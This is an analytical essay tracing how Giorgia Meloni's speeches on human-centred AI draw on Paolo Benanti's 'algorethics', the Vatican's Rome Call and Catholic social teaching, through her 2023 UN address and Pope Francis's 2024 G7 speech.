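# The Catholic and conservative sources of Giorgia Meloni's human-centred view of AI

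## Algorethics, Catholic social teaching and Meloni's conservatism

Giorgia Meloni has been prime minister of Italy since October 2022 and leads Brothers of Italy, a party that wants to protect the nation, inherited identity and the family. Since 2023 she has argued in speeches at home and abroad that artificial intelligence (AI) must serve the human person. Some of her language on the subject comes from the Catholic Church, as do some of her allies.

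Meloni's position had precedents. By 2023 a Franciscan friar had coined the word "algorethics" for building moral limits into software, and a Vatican academy had persuaded Microsoft and IBM to sign a short statement of principles. Both efforts drew on more than a century of Church teaching on industry and society. Meloni also had her own convictions about what modern economies do to people, which predated her interest in AI. These sources overlap, and secular institutions were using much the same language, so identifying what she took from each requires care.

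### Paolo Benanti and algorethics

The friar is Paolo Benanti, a priest of the Third Order Regular of St Francis, born in Rome in 1973. In 2012 he completed a doctorate in moral theology, with a thesis on the cyborg and the human body, at the Pontifical Gregorian University, where he still teaches. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, made him a corresponding member in 2018, with AI as his field. He advised Pope Francis on AI and now advises Pope Leo XIV.

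Meloni used Benanti's term "algorethics" at the UN on 20 September 2023, before he held either of his public posts on AI. His university, the Pontifical Gregorian University (2024), dates his appointment to the United Nations' advisory body on AI to 26 October 2023 and his Italian government appointment to 5 January 2024. According to ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024), the Italian post put him in charge of a commission on AI and information, replacing Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister who had resigned that same day. 9colonne's *Italy's government appoints Franciscan friar to set AI rules* reports that Amato left in a dispute with Meloni. The post is narrower than it sounds, because the commission belongs to the prime minister's office but deals with news and publishing.

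Benanti coined "algorethics" (in Italian *algoretica*) in 2018, in a book whose title sets it against "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. Pope Francis first used the word in November 2019, according to the Rome Call's website (2023). Benanti defines it in an interview with SIR, the Italian bishops' news agency (*Artificial intelligence. Paolo Benanti*). Because machines decide using numerical values and moral values are not numerical, he says, algorethics would consist of "tables of values, principles and norms translated into the language of machines".

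His example of such a translation is doubt. A programmer builds a kind of uncertainty into the system so that, in doubtful cases, it prompts a human being to validate the decision.

Benanti gives no further engineering detail, but a hospital program shows how the idea could work. Suppose the program scores each chest scan from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a tumour. A simple version answers "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it. A version with doubt built in answers "yes" above 0.8 and "no" below 0.2, and sends everything in between to a doctor. These two thresholds put into code the moral principle that no machine alone should settle a grave and uncertain matter about a person. Engineers have long used such rules, which they call a reject option.

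The example also shows two limits of the method. First, somebody has to choose the two numbers, and that choice is a moral one because the width of the band determines whether doctors are overwhelmed with cases or left out. Second, a program that is confidently wrong won't refer the case to a doctor. Benanti has nonetheless continued to support the idea. On his appointment in January 2024, 9colonne quoted him wishing that ChatGPT could doubt its own answers.

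Elsewhere, Benanti (2023) uses "algorethics" to mean much more than a design rule. In *The urgency of an algorethics*, a talk for a meeting of Jewish, Christian and Muslim representatives, he argued that an "engineers' ethic" of good standards and transparent production is not enough, because good design does not make a weapon less dangerous. He compared AI to a car. Working brakes do not settle where the driver should go, and he considered the destination the real question. He still wanted "ethical guardrails" to keep the car on the road.

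When Meloni told the UN that algorethics meant giving an ethics to algorithms, she drew criticism on the mailing list of Turin's Nexa Center for Internet and Society. In the thread *L' "Intelligenza Artificiale" nel discorso di Giorgia Meloni, alle Nazioni Unite*, Diego Latella objected that the phrase puts all the responsibility on the technology and seems to leave none with the people who make, sell and use it. Another member of the list asked when to expect psychopathic algorithms.

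Benanti had already answered a version of this in an interview that Giuseppe "Beppe" Attardi (2023) copied into the same discussion. Benanti said that by algorethics he meant a guardrail that keeps the machine on its road and prevents some bad outcomes. The term cannot mean ethical awareness in the machine, he said, because a machine is not a someone. He added that an ethical engineer is not enough, and that society needs a space where people can ask what algorithms do and what they are for. Attardi concluded that Meloni's wording had distorted Benanti's meaning.

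That is only partly fair to her, since a reader of Benanti's own formula, values translated into the language of machines, could well shorten it to "ethics for algorithms". The shorter version leaves out the human being who answers the machine's query and the public that may ask why the machine exists. The guardrail image also does not fully answer Latella's complaint, because someone builds and owns a guardrail, and the image leaves open who pays when it fails. In the interview with SIR, Benanti favoured independent bodies to certify the use of such machines. But he did not take a side on whether robots should have legal personality, and instead set out the case for it (insurance and compensation for victims) and the case against (manufacturers might escape responsibility).

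### The Rome Call

A firmer line on responsibility appears in the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), the document through which Benanti's word reached companies and governments. It defines "algor-ethics" as the ethical use of AI according to six principles:

- transparency: people must be able to get an explanation of how AI systems work
- inclusion: the needs of all human beings count, so that everyone can benefit
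- responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly
- impartiality: AI must not create bias or act on it
- reliability: AI must work dependably
- security and privacy: AI must work securely and respect its users' privacy

The third principle places the duty on people. *The call*, a later summary on the Rome Call website, renames it "accountability" and states more precisely that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. This answers Latella's objection more directly than the guardrail does, at least as a statement of principle.

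Rome Call's *The First Signatories* names the five people who signed the Call in Rome on 28 February 2020. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia signed for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM and Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The fifth was Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for innovation, whom the FAO (2021) also listed as a signatory on the first anniversary. Pisano served under Giuseppe Conte, whose government Meloni opposed in parliament, so the Italian state's link with the Call predates Meloni's premiership by more than two years. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) notes that Google, Facebook and Amazon were not among the signatories.

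Signing committed them to little. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. In the website's later, stronger summary, signatories "commit to follow and comply". Neither version sets a deadline, requires a report, assigns anyone to check compliance or provides a penalty, so a company could sign without changing anything.

Tafani argues in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* that technology companies use talk of "AI ethics" to escape legal regulation and keep a good reputation while they carry on as before. This criticism fits the Call's form better than its content. The Call's sponsors had no power to make law, but they asked for it as well as for goodwill. The text describes legal rules as indispensable in some cases, asks for new regulation of high-risk technologies such as facial recognition, and suggests a "duty of explanation"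 for automated decisions.

The Call is remarkably secular for a Vatican document. It repeatedly quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never mentions God. It asks for technology that leaves human beings "supported rather than gradually replaced", a concern that trade unionists could share. The secular language suited a text that Microsoft was to sign, but it makes the Call's influence harder to trace, because a politician who repeated its ideas without the word "algorethics" would sound like someone quoting the UN.

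### The teaching behind it

The Academy's secular wording is based on Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of doctrine on society, the economy and work. This teaching is usually dated from *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on industrial workers, and now includes Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical. Four of its principles bear on AI.

The first principle is human dignity. Every person has worth simply by being human, and in Catholic teaching this is because God made human beings in his own image. That worth therefore does not depend on intelligence or output. A clerk outperformed by a machine has no less dignity, but an employer who treats the clerk as an inferior machine violates that dignity.

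In 1965 the Second Vatican Council defined the common good as, roughly, the social conditions that allow people to flourish, both in groups and as individuals. The Rome Call comes close to that definition when it asks for living conditions in which "both groups and individual members" can express themselves fully. Benanti relies on the same principle when he tells SIR that not all progress is development. For him, innovation is development only when it serves the common good as the Church's social doctrine understands it.

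Solidarity is the duty people owe one another because their lives are bound together. John Paul II insisted that it meant a lasting commitment rather than a passing feeling of pity. Subsidiarity, which Pius XI formulated in 1931, is the principle that larger bodies should not take over what families, associations, towns and other smaller bodies can do for themselves, but should help them when they cannot manage.

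These principles do not determine a policy on AI. Solidarity can support worldwide rules, since the harm crosses borders, while subsidiarity can support keeping decisions close to the people they affect. Conservatives often like subsidiarity because it gives them an argument against Brussels, but it limits national governments in the same way. In Italy, politicians of many parties use this vocabulary. Christian Democrats governed the country for most of the half-century after the war, and Catholics of the left and the right both grew up with these words. An Italian prime minister who speaks of dignity and the common good may therefore have learned the terms from a pope or from almost any predecessor.

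### Meloni before AI

Meloni described what she believed threatened the person several years before she turned to algorithms. On 30 March 2019, as an opposition leader, she spoke in Verona to the World Congress of Families, an international gathering of campaigners for what they call the natural family. In *Address to the World Congress of Families XIII*, Meloni (2019) argued that the family had become an enemy because it gives people an identity. She said that national, religious, gender and family identity were all under attack, and that she was no longer supposed to call herself Italian, Christian, woman and mother, but had to be "citizen X, gender X, parent 1, parent 2".

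"I must be a number", Meloni then complained, because a person without identity or roots becomes "the perfect slave" of financial speculators, and the perfect consumer. Earlier in the speech she had applied the same thought to the sick, citing Alfie Evans, a British toddler whose life support a hospital withdrew in 2018 against his parents' wishes. If doctors and judges could call his life futile, she asked, how long would it be before society wrote off the disabled, the old, or anyone else who fell short as a consumer?

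Much of this sounds Catholic. Pope Francis had for years made a similar protest against what he called the "throwaway culture". But Meloni cited no pope in Verona, and she told her audience that she believed in God but took no "confessional" approach to the matter and fought for "secular common sense". A few minutes later she promised to defend God, country and family, and called each person's unique genetic code sacred. The secular and religious statements are both sincere enough as politics, but together they make the speech poor evidence that she drew on Church doctrine.

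Meloni's conservatism also differs in substance from Catholic teaching, which holds that a person's worth does not depend on nationality. Meloni said in Verona that she would defend "every single human being", but the danger she described was the loss of roots, and her remedy was to protect the nation and the family that supply them.

Her debt is much plainer in her February 2020 speech opening the National Conservatism Conference in Rome, which the Israeli political theorist Yoram Hazony and his Edmund Burke Foundation organised. Meloni (2020) called John Paul II the "patriot Pope", quoted his book *Memory and Identity*, and credited him with the idea that the homeland, like the family, is a "natural society" rooted in human nature. She took from him the ideas that suited a defender of nations, including a right not to have to emigrate, which she used to argue against mass immigration. The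 Church was one authority among several in the speech, which also invoked Roger Scruton, J. R. R. Tolkien and Ronald Reagan.

Meloni did not mention AI, although the Rome Call was less than four weeks away in the same city. She mentioned technology companies once, when she complained of censorship by the new priests of the single permitted way of thinking in Menlo Park, the Californian home of Facebook. Her main opponents were high finance and supranational institutions. She kept to the theme in office. On 14 September 2023, six days before she spoke at the UN, she was still warning, in *Speech at the Budapest Demographic Summit* (Meloni, 2023), of "citizens-consumers" cut off from family and community. Concern about a technology that might make workers interchangeable or unnecessary would fit this view with very little adjustment, and she would not need a theologian to make the connection.

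### Borrowing and resemblance

A shared theme is not enough to show that Meloni borrowed an idea, but a named source or a distinctive word is. She borrowed from John Paul II in 2020, when she named both the man and the book. She also borrowed the word "algorethics", which one identifiable person had coined five years before she used it and which had circulated mainly around the Vatican and the Rome Call. A Catholic preacher could easily have written her line about being a number, but it shows only a resemblance to Catholic teaching.

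A borrowed word in a speech shows only that Meloni or someone on her staff picked it up, and Latella remarked that it is easy to have someone else write fine words on such subjects. Whether Meloni also adopted the idea depends on what she did with it afterwards. Similarly, Benanti's appointment is good evidence that her government trusted him, but weaker evidence that it adopted his views.

"Human-centred AI", meaning AI that serves people and stays under their control, fails the test altogether. The European Commission put "human-centric artificial intelligence" in the title of a policy paper in April 2019, and the OECD listed "human-centred values" among its AI principles the following month. In spring 2023 the G7 used the same language in talks around its Hiroshima process on AI, which its leaders launched at a summit Meloni attended.

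Church circles also used the phrase. Benanti told SIR that his doubting machine would lead to a "Human Centered AI", and the congress that ended with the signing of the Rome Call had the subtitle "For a Human-centric Artificial Intelligence", according to Rome Call's *Speeches*. Meloni could later have found the phrase in a Vatican programme or in her own G7 briefing papers, and the wording alone is not enough to identify her source.

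## Meloni's speech to the United Nations, September 2023

Meloni addressed the UN General Assembly on the evening of Wednesday 20 September 2023. She spoke in Italian, and La Voce di New York (2023) noted that the hall was less full than on Tuesday morning. The video runs for about fourteen minutes, with less than three on AI. Damiano Verzulli, who started the Nexa mailing list discussion that Beppe Attardi joined, remarked that the press had covered the speech widely but that he had found nothing in depth on the AI passage.

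In the speech, the passage on AI comes last in a series of threats to the human being, which Meloni reached through an argument about nations. Read without that context, it can look like a statement of technology policy.

### From the nation to the human being

Meloni began by naming two premises that give the UN its meaning, the Nation and Reason (*Prime Minister Meloni's speech at the 78th United Nations General Assembly*, official translation, 2023). Nations exist, she said, because people have an innate need to belong to a community and to share its memory, laws and customs, and nations use reason instead of force to settle their disputes. She concluded that those who promise peace in a world without nations or borders are telling a "utopistic and self-serving" story, and that no state may return to force. In her account, Russia's invasion of Ukraine violates both premises.

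All this is much the same national conservatism she had advocated in Verona and Rome. The Italian text, *Intervento del Presidente del Consiglio Meloni alla 78ma Assemblea Generale* (2023), is more pointed than the English. In it, Meloni says that people need to feel part of a "comunità di destino" (community of destiny), which the translator reduced to "a community".

Meloni then turned to people-smuggling, the longest theme of the speech. She quoted the UN Charter's "faith in the dignity and worth of the human person" and asked how an organisation founded on those words could ignore traffickers selling places on unsafe boats. She therefore introduced dignity through a secular text, although John Paul II had quoted the same words to the same assembly in 1979.

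Her remedy was a worldwide fight against traffickers and investment in Africa to secure "the first of rights", the right not to have to emigrate. In 2020 she had credited John Paul II with that right, but she did not name him as its source in New York. His 1979 address, which she quoted a few minutes later, lists a right to migrate within a country and across borders. The two rights are compatible, since people can be free to leave without being forced to. Meloni allowed for legal migration, but as a matter of agreement between states rather than a right of the migrant.

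She then widened the subject. She said that invasions, the concentration of wealth, spreading poverty and the return of slavery all put "the sacredness of the human being" at risk. Even a tool that seemed likely to improve human welfare could prove dangerous on a closer look, she said, giving AI as her example. "Sacredness" is a religious word, but she had used similar language in 2019, when she called each person's genetic code sacred. Her wording resembles Catholic teaching, but this does not show that she took it from there.

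### The argument about AI

Meloni argued that technology is developing faster than governments can manage its effects. Progress used to improve human abilities, she said, and where machines did replace people, they took over physical tasks and freed workers for intellectual and organisational ones. In her view, AI now threatens to replace the intellect. She warned that the consequences could be devastating, particularly for the job market, because more and more people "will no longer be necessary" in a world where a few hold the power and wealth. She therefore said that AI cannot remain a free zone without rules, and called for global governance mechanisms to keep it within ethical limits and at the service of humanity, and for the world to put "Algor-ethics" into practice.

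Whether AI differs from earlier machines in this way is a question for her later speeches on work. Even if it does, the remedy is not well suited to the problem she describes. Her worry is largely about distribution: if the owners of machines stop needing workers, the income goes to the owners and the workers lose their bargaining power. Taxes, competition law and labour law might address that, but a rule inside a program that refers doubtful cases to a human being does not. Attardi argued similarly in the Nexa discussion that the gravest problem was economic and social inequality and that algorethics was not the solution.

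The mismatch probably arose because Meloni identified the problems before she adopted the term "algorethics". On 16 May 2023 she spoke in Reykjavik to the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. *President Meloni's speech at the fourth Council of Europe Summit* (2023) already includes the unprecedented speed of technology, the "free zones without rules", the replacement of human capabilities, the concentration of wealth and every person's "sacred uniqueness". It lacks the UN speech's contrast between physical work and the intellect, its call for global mechanisms, and algorethics. In Reykjavik she presented respect for the individual as the founding value of European identity, without mentioning the Church.

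Her known conversations about AI between the two speeches were with people from business and diplomacy. On 15 June she received Elon Musk in Rome, and La Voce di New York reported that they discussed AI's risks and the falling birth rate. In late July she spent two hours in Washington with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, according to the Italian Government's *President Meloni meets with Henry Kissinger in Washington* (2023). In a television interview recorded on the same trip, she said that Musk had done nothing to reassure her, according to Decode39's *Meloni calls for global AI governance ahead of Rome-led G-7*.

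She also met Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. Decode39's *Meloni talks AI with Hoffman, eyes Italian-led G-7 to promote governance* lists her earlier efforts on AI but not the UN speech, so the meeting probably came shortly before it. In its note on their talk, the Italian Government covered jobs, democracy and ethics, and insisted that people and their identities, "including their spiritual identities", must remain at the heart of everything. This is strikingly religious language for a meeting with a technology investor. The note doesn't attribute it to Hoffman, and "identity" was Meloni's favourite word long before she took up AI.

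Calls for new rules like hers were already common in politics. The day before she spoke, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same assembly that new technologies require "new and innovative forms of governance" (UNRIC, *UNGA78*, 2023). Technology at the service of humanity was an equally familiar phrase in secular institutions. "Algor-ethics" is the only element of the AI passage that she demonstrably took from a Catholic source.

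### The quotation from John Paul II

Meloni's other clear borrowing comes in her last sentence before the thanks. She recalled that "a great man, saint and statesman" had said in that hall on 2 October 1979 that politics, within nations or between them, starts with human beings, is carried on by them and exists for their sake.

Meloni's quotation is accurate. In the Vatican's Italian text, *Discorso del Santo Padre Giovanni Paolo II all'Assemblea Generale delle Nazioni Unite*, John Paul II (1979) wrote that politics comes "dall'uomo", is exercised "mediante l'uomo" and is "per l'uomo". Meloni said "attraverso l'uomo" for the middle phrase, which changes "by means of" to "through" without changing the meaning. It is less certain that the assembly heard the line in 1979, because the *Georgia Bulletin*, an American Catholic newspaper, printed John Paul II's prepared text the same month as the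 speech with a note that he had delivered a shorter version.

In the English version, *Address of His Holiness John Paul II (1979)*, the pope told the delegates just before the line Meloni quoted that they represented states but "above all" individual human beings. He went on to warn, in a passage Meloni left out, that politics cut off from this purpose becomes an end in itself and can come to contradict humanity. The line therefore limits what states may do.

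The two speeches also take up their subjects in opposite order. John Paul II began with the individual person and ended by wishing that all nations, even the smallest and those without full sovereignty, should live in the truth of their own history. Meloni began with the nation and ended with the human being. They disagree less than this suggests, because he too described everyone as a member of a nation. But his argument makes nations answerable to persons, while hers begins with the person's need for a nation.

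Other parts of the 1979 address would have better supported Meloni's argument about AI. John Paul II said that human progress must be measured by moral life as well as by science and technology. He wanted technical development to serve "what constitutes man", and he called the gap between the excessively rich and the destitute a grave symptom in any society. Meloni made related points about technology and inequality but did not cite him for them. She, or whoever drafted the speech, seems to have cited him to give it an authoritative ending rather than to support an argument about AI.

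### National sovereignty and global rules

Meloni opened her speech by defending nations and borders, but went on to ask for global control of AI. In 2020 she had counted supranational institutions among her chief opponents, and her admirers still heard that earlier message in 2023. The Conservative's *President Meloni traces route to the United Nations* (2023) praised her for going on the attack in defence of nations and identities.

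Taking office probably explains part of the change, since prime ministers have to work with international bodies that opposition leaders can attack. But her two positions are also compatible if "global governance" means nations acting jointly rather than a government above them. Under her second premise, Reason, the UN was already a meeting place for nations that remain different. She likewise wanted states to cooperate worldwide against trafficking, so that criminals would no longer decide who reaches Europe. Like smuggling, AI crosses borders, and governments acting together might regain control that none of them has alone.

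Her other statements support this reading. According to Decode39, she said in the July interview that purely national measures would have little effect, and that politicians must not repeat the mistake they made with globalisation, which they left unchecked and then tried to catch up with. National conservatives commonly blame globalisation for weakening nations. Meloni's complaint was that states had governed it too little, so rules agreed between states could count as a defence of the nation.

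Two weeks after her UN speech, Meloni addressed both national interests and international cooperation in a message opening ComoLake, a conference on digital innovation at Cernobbio on Lake Como. She said that her government's digital strategy aimed to protect national interests by reducing dependence on other states, and that single nations could not face AI alone (Meloni, 2023). She has continued to combine the two positions. At the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, Adnkronos quoted her as saying that no state could govern the challenges of the time by itself. A year later she asked for a UN reform that would respect national sovereignty and be open to shared solutions, according to Prima Pagina News' *ONU* (2025).

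Meloni wanted mechanisms to "ensure" that technologies respect ethical boundaries. If a country sheltered a company that ignored the agreed limits, other states would have to either override that country's sovereignty by compelling it to act or rely on its goodwill. Meloni proposed no treaty, regulator or penalty that would show which she meant.

In practice her government has accepted binding rules in Europe. Decode39's *AI at centre stage as Meloni meets Gates, readies national strategy* reports that the government welcomed the agreement on the EU's AI Act, which applies in every member state. Wider international arrangements have been much looser. The G7's code of conduct for AI companies, which followed in autumn 2023, was voluntary. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, but the Holy See Mission (2026), which welcomed the panel, described its task as issuing assessments of risks and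 impacts.

Catholic teaching goes further than Meloni does here. The 1979 address recommends *Pacem in Terris*, the 1963 encyclical in which John XXIII argued that worldwide problems require a public authority with worldwide reach. A politician could have taken the Church's case for global rules from the encyclical, but it would have fit poorly with the opening of Meloni's speech.

### Benanti and the autumn of 2023

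Benanti, whose word Meloni used, may have been with her in New York. The evidence is a remark by Attardi, who wrote two days after the speech that Benanti had apparently inspired her, "being also at her side at the UN", but gave no source. The Italian Government's *President Meloni at the 78th UN General Assembly* (2023) names seven people she met that day, from Volodymyr Zelensky to the president of the International Olympic Committee. It does not name Benanti, but such a list might not include an adviser.

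The Rome Call website's article on the speech is more telling because it doesn't mention that Benanti was there. The article, datelined New York, credits him with the word and identifies him as scientific director of the foundation behind the Call, which had every reason to mention his attendance. Italy's Mission to the UN described a later discussion in New York at which Benanti spoke, but that was after his appointment to the UN's advisory body in October. His presence at the speech remains unconfirmed, but Meloni drew on his ideas whether or not he was there.

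Meloni continued to use the word "algorethics" after the speech. At ComoLake on 5 October she repeated most of the New York passage, but called the possible consequences "unpredictable" instead of "devastating". She said that someone had coined the word to show the way forward, but did not say who. By then, according to Decode39's *Rome to lead the charge on AI governance, vows Meloni*, she was using it consistently for Italy's approach to regulation.

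On 2 November she was the only prime minister from the EU at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bollettino ADAPT's *Il mio canto libero* (2023) quotes her as saying that the "number one priority" was to make AI centred on human beings and controlled by them. She also announced a conference in Rome on how AI could help workers rather than replace them. The quoted wording is common in politics, and most of the governments present could have used it.

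Maurizio Sacconi, the former labour minister who wrote the article, took the promise of human control further than Meloni had, arguing that it requires workers who take part critically in production instead of carrying out orders from above. He also preferred flexible contracts to rigid laws, because he thought such laws rest on distrust of people and their associations. His position is close to subsidiarity and much less favourable to regulation than what Meloni had asked for in New York.

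The following week, Meloni explicitly acknowledged her Catholic sources when she spoke to the ministers on her government's digital transition committee. Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead* reports that she called AI the greatest "intellectual, practical and anthropological challenge of this era". The word "anthropological" has Catholic associations in Italy, where Benedict XVI's readers would remember his claim that the social question had become an anthropological one. But much of the speech was about power and money. She compared AI to energy as a source of advantage between states, warned of tensions and even conflict, and feared for the middle class. On ethics, she cited the Rome Call as the starting point for algorethics and thanked Benanti by name.

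## Pope Francis at the G7 summit, 2024

Italy took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2024, which let Meloni shape the agenda and choose the guests for a year. She invited Pope Francis to address the other leaders. Her own messages before the summit were less consistently Catholic than the invitation suggests. She used the Church's vocabulary most when she announced the visit, and hardly at all when she addressed an Italian technology conference or foreign governments.

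### From March to May

On 12 March, in *President Meloni’s video message to the event ‘L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia’*, Meloni (2024) called AI the greatest revolution of our time and a challenge "from an anthropological point of view" as well as an economic and social one. An anthropological challenge concerns what a human being is. She explained it with the argument from her UN speech that AI, unlike earlier machines, threatens to replace the human intellect.

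Meloni said that there "can and must be an Italian way" to develop and govern AI. She promised a supervisory authority, a law to supplement the EU's AI Act, and €1 billion of investment with the help of the state lender, Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. Otto Lanzavecchia, an Italian journalist writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, thought the sum was small compared with what others were spending. Meloni asked for ethical rules centred on people, but she did not mention the Church, the Rome Call or algorethics.

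A few hours later Benanti spoke by video from Geneva as guest of honour at a symposium on AI and jobs that the Italian Embassy in Washington (2024) organised. The other speakers came from the White House, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, the AFL-CIO union federation and the International Monetary Fund. Benanti said that technology becomes a form of power once the public uses it, and that people should question the technology itself as well as regulate it. The embassy reported that growing inequality emerged from the discussion as AI's main threat, a worry Meloni had also voiced at the UN.

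On 26 April 2024, Meloni announced that Francis would attend the summit's session on AI. The official text, the Italian Government's *G7* (2024), contains nearly all her Catholic material on AI. She praised the work that the Holy See had begun with the Rome Call and said that Italy would bring it to the other leaders' attention. She again defined algorethics as giving ethics to algorithms, the wording that Latella had criticised the year before. She predicted that Francis's presence would make a "decisive contribution" to a regulatory, ethical and cultural framework for AI, and closed with a line from John Paul II that she had also quoted in New York.

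Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in an NPR report carried by LAist that the Italian government also wanted new signatories for the Call. The Conservative's *Pope Francis at the G7 in Puglia* (2024) noted that the networking company Cisco had signed it that same week. The article also said that Meloni's party was campaigning in the June European elections for a common research centre, stronger copyright, and a European "control room" to govern AI's social effects and protect jobs. The control room is a surprising proposal from a party so wary of Brussels, but it fits Meloni's view that states had governed globalisation too little.

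Meloni then sent a video message to the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. She warned that more and more workers could become "useless" and that the middle classes could disappear (Meloni, 2024, *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit*). She asked for global governance that respected different national approaches. She mentioned Francis's upcoming visit but not the Rome Call or algorethics.

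In the Italian text published by Agenzia Vista (2024), Meloni said she wanted AI to be "a misura d'uomo, controllata dall'uomo" (on a human scale, controlled by humans) and to have the human being as its end. The sentence is somewhat similar in rhythm to John Paul II's line about politics. But Italians also use "a misura d'uomo" to describe a pleasant town, and Kant had taught secular Europeans to treat people as ends, so the message shows only a resemblance to Catholic language. It also promised a G7 action plan on AI in the labour market.

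### Francis's argument

The session took place on the afternoon of 14 June at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Puglia, before the G7 leaders and guests from countries including India, Brazil, Kenya and Türkiye. In *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'*, Meloni (2024) mentioned AI in only one clause, about "the opportunities it opens up and the risks it hides", and made no argument of her own about it. She spent longer thanking Francis and discussing the guest list, insisting that the G7 would never accept a story of "the West against the rest".

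Francis told the leaders that he had brought a long and a short version of his speech and would read only the short one, according to the Holy See Press Office transcript (2024). *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024) contains the long version, including a technical section he skipped, where he wrote that generative AI only repackages what it finds and develops no new concepts. Later models have made that claim hard to defend, but his main argument does not depend on it.

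Francis began with the scriptural teaching that God gave people skill and understanding for every craft. He said AI is therefore a product of a creative potential that comes from God. He called it an "affascinante e tremendo" tool, which the Vatican translated as "exciting and fearsome". He said it could widen access to knowledge and relieve people of exhausting work, or it could deepen injustice between rich and poor countries and between social classes.

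He then distinguished a choice from a decision. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being chooses too, but can also decide "in his heart". The long version describes a decision as a practical judgement that requires wisdom. As an example, it discusses programs that some courts use to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, to help a judge decide on home confinement. Such a program may draw on the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and an unpaid parking fine from years ago can affect the result. Francis objected that such data can carry prejudice, and that a machine cannot take into account that people change and can surprise us.

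Francis's main claim is about authority. He argued that people lose something essential to their dignity if they depend on machines for decisions about their own lives, however good the predictions are. A statistician could reply that judges also have prejudices and that a program at least applies its criteria consistently, but this answers only the objection about accuracy. A judge who approves every recommendation the program makes is a harder problem for Francis, because the human decision is then only a formality. Francis asked for "significant" human control over the machine's process of choosing, but he did not say how a court or an army would recognise it.

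Francis was most definite about war, saying that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He urged the leaders to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and to ban their use, starting with more human control over them.

Francis then said twice that no innovation is neutral. He argued that technology always arranges power, because it enables some people to act and prevents others from doing so, and that it carries its makers' worldview. Benanti had said something similar in Washington three months earlier. *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale*, a commentary in the Italian online newspaper Il Sussidiario, took it as obvious that someone with technical knowledge had written large parts of the speech, but named nobody. Benanti, as Francis's adviser, is a plausible contributor, though the similarity does not prove it.

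Francis recommended the Rome Call and algorethics, which he described as an "ethical moderation" of algorithms. He said people with different values may never agree on how to rank those values, but they can find shared principles for resolving dilemmas. He also warned that AI could strengthen what he called the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating everything, including people, as material for technical control. He said only a "healthy politics" that worked for the long-term common good could prevent this.

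At this point Francis departed from his script to recommend *Lord of the World*, Robert Hugh Benson's 1907 novel, which he said shows a future without politics in which everything becomes uniform. Meloni, who at the UN had attacked the dream of a world without nations, could have agreed. She would have found less to agree with in the line he had just quoted from his encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, that political power finds it hard to accept its duty to the common good in a national project, and harder still in a project for all humanity.

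ANSA reported that after Pope Francis's speech, Meloni called his words "an inspiration for each of us" and thanked him for staying to hear the others. She then asked the press to leave the room, so any answer she gave to his argument that day was in private.

### What the leaders adopted

The Associated Press was generous in judging, in *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address a G7 summit* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), that the final statement "largely reflected his concerns". In their preamble, the G7 leaders thanked Francis for his presence and "his contribution" and promised to uphold human dignity. Their section on AI promised a "human-centered" digital transformation, a phrase that need not have come from Francis, and mentioned neither the Rome Call nor algorethics. The leaders built on their own Hiroshima process of 2023, adding a way to monitor its voluntary code of conduct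 and a "brand" for companies that take part.

Unlike Francis, the G7 leaders did not call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They recognised a need for a framework for "responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged more states to endorse existing declarations on the subject. They came closer to him on the courts, stating that AI must not interfere with judges' power to decide. This matches his example about prisoners, but he had left that example out of the speech he delivered, and judicial independence is an old principle with many defenders.

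The leaders' most practical new commitment was an action plan on AI in the world of work, which they asked their labour ministers to write. The plan was meant to support decent work, workers' rights and retraining, and to address risks to the labour market. The leaders also encouraged their competition authorities to watch the AI industry, which is relevant to Meloni's fear of concentrated wealth.

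The labour ministers of the G7 (2024) agreed the plan in September and promised retraining for workers whom AI displaces. The L7 and B7, which represent trade unions and employers at the G7, called it the first international initiative of its kind with a strong focus on labour. They also wanted the gains from AI to be "fairly redistributed" among workers, which the leaders had not promised. The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) was less enthusiastic, and titled its response *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*. In 2025 the G7 leaders promised to carry the plan forward, partly through a voluntary collection of best practices.

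Meloni deserves some of the credit for this. She had announced the plan in Seoul and had repeatedly raised concerns about AI and jobs in her speeches since 2023. Francis hardly mentioned employment in his Puglia address, and where he did, he counted handing exhausting work to machines among AI's benefits. His speech therefore had little influence on the part of the G7 text closest to Meloni's argument.

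### Meloni at the UN in September

Three months after the G7 summit, Meloni returned to New York and spoke about AI on two consecutive days. At the Summit of the Future on 23 September, she called AI a "great multiplier" and asked what people wanted to multiply (*UNGA79*). She said AI would serve the common good if it helped to cure diseases, but the results could be catastrophic if it further upset the global balance of power. She added that machines would not answer such questions and that "politics must do it".

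This is the nearest she came to Francis's speech. Like him, she treated AI as a tool that people can use for good or bad ends, and said that politics should direct it. But she described AI as a multiplier, which is neutral because it enlarges whatever purpose its user brings to it. Francis went further, arguing that the makers of a technology build their own purposes and power into it. Meloni left out this argument, and with it the reason to question the technology as well as its users. Her support for political control of AI did not depend on Francis, because she had been calling for it since 2023.

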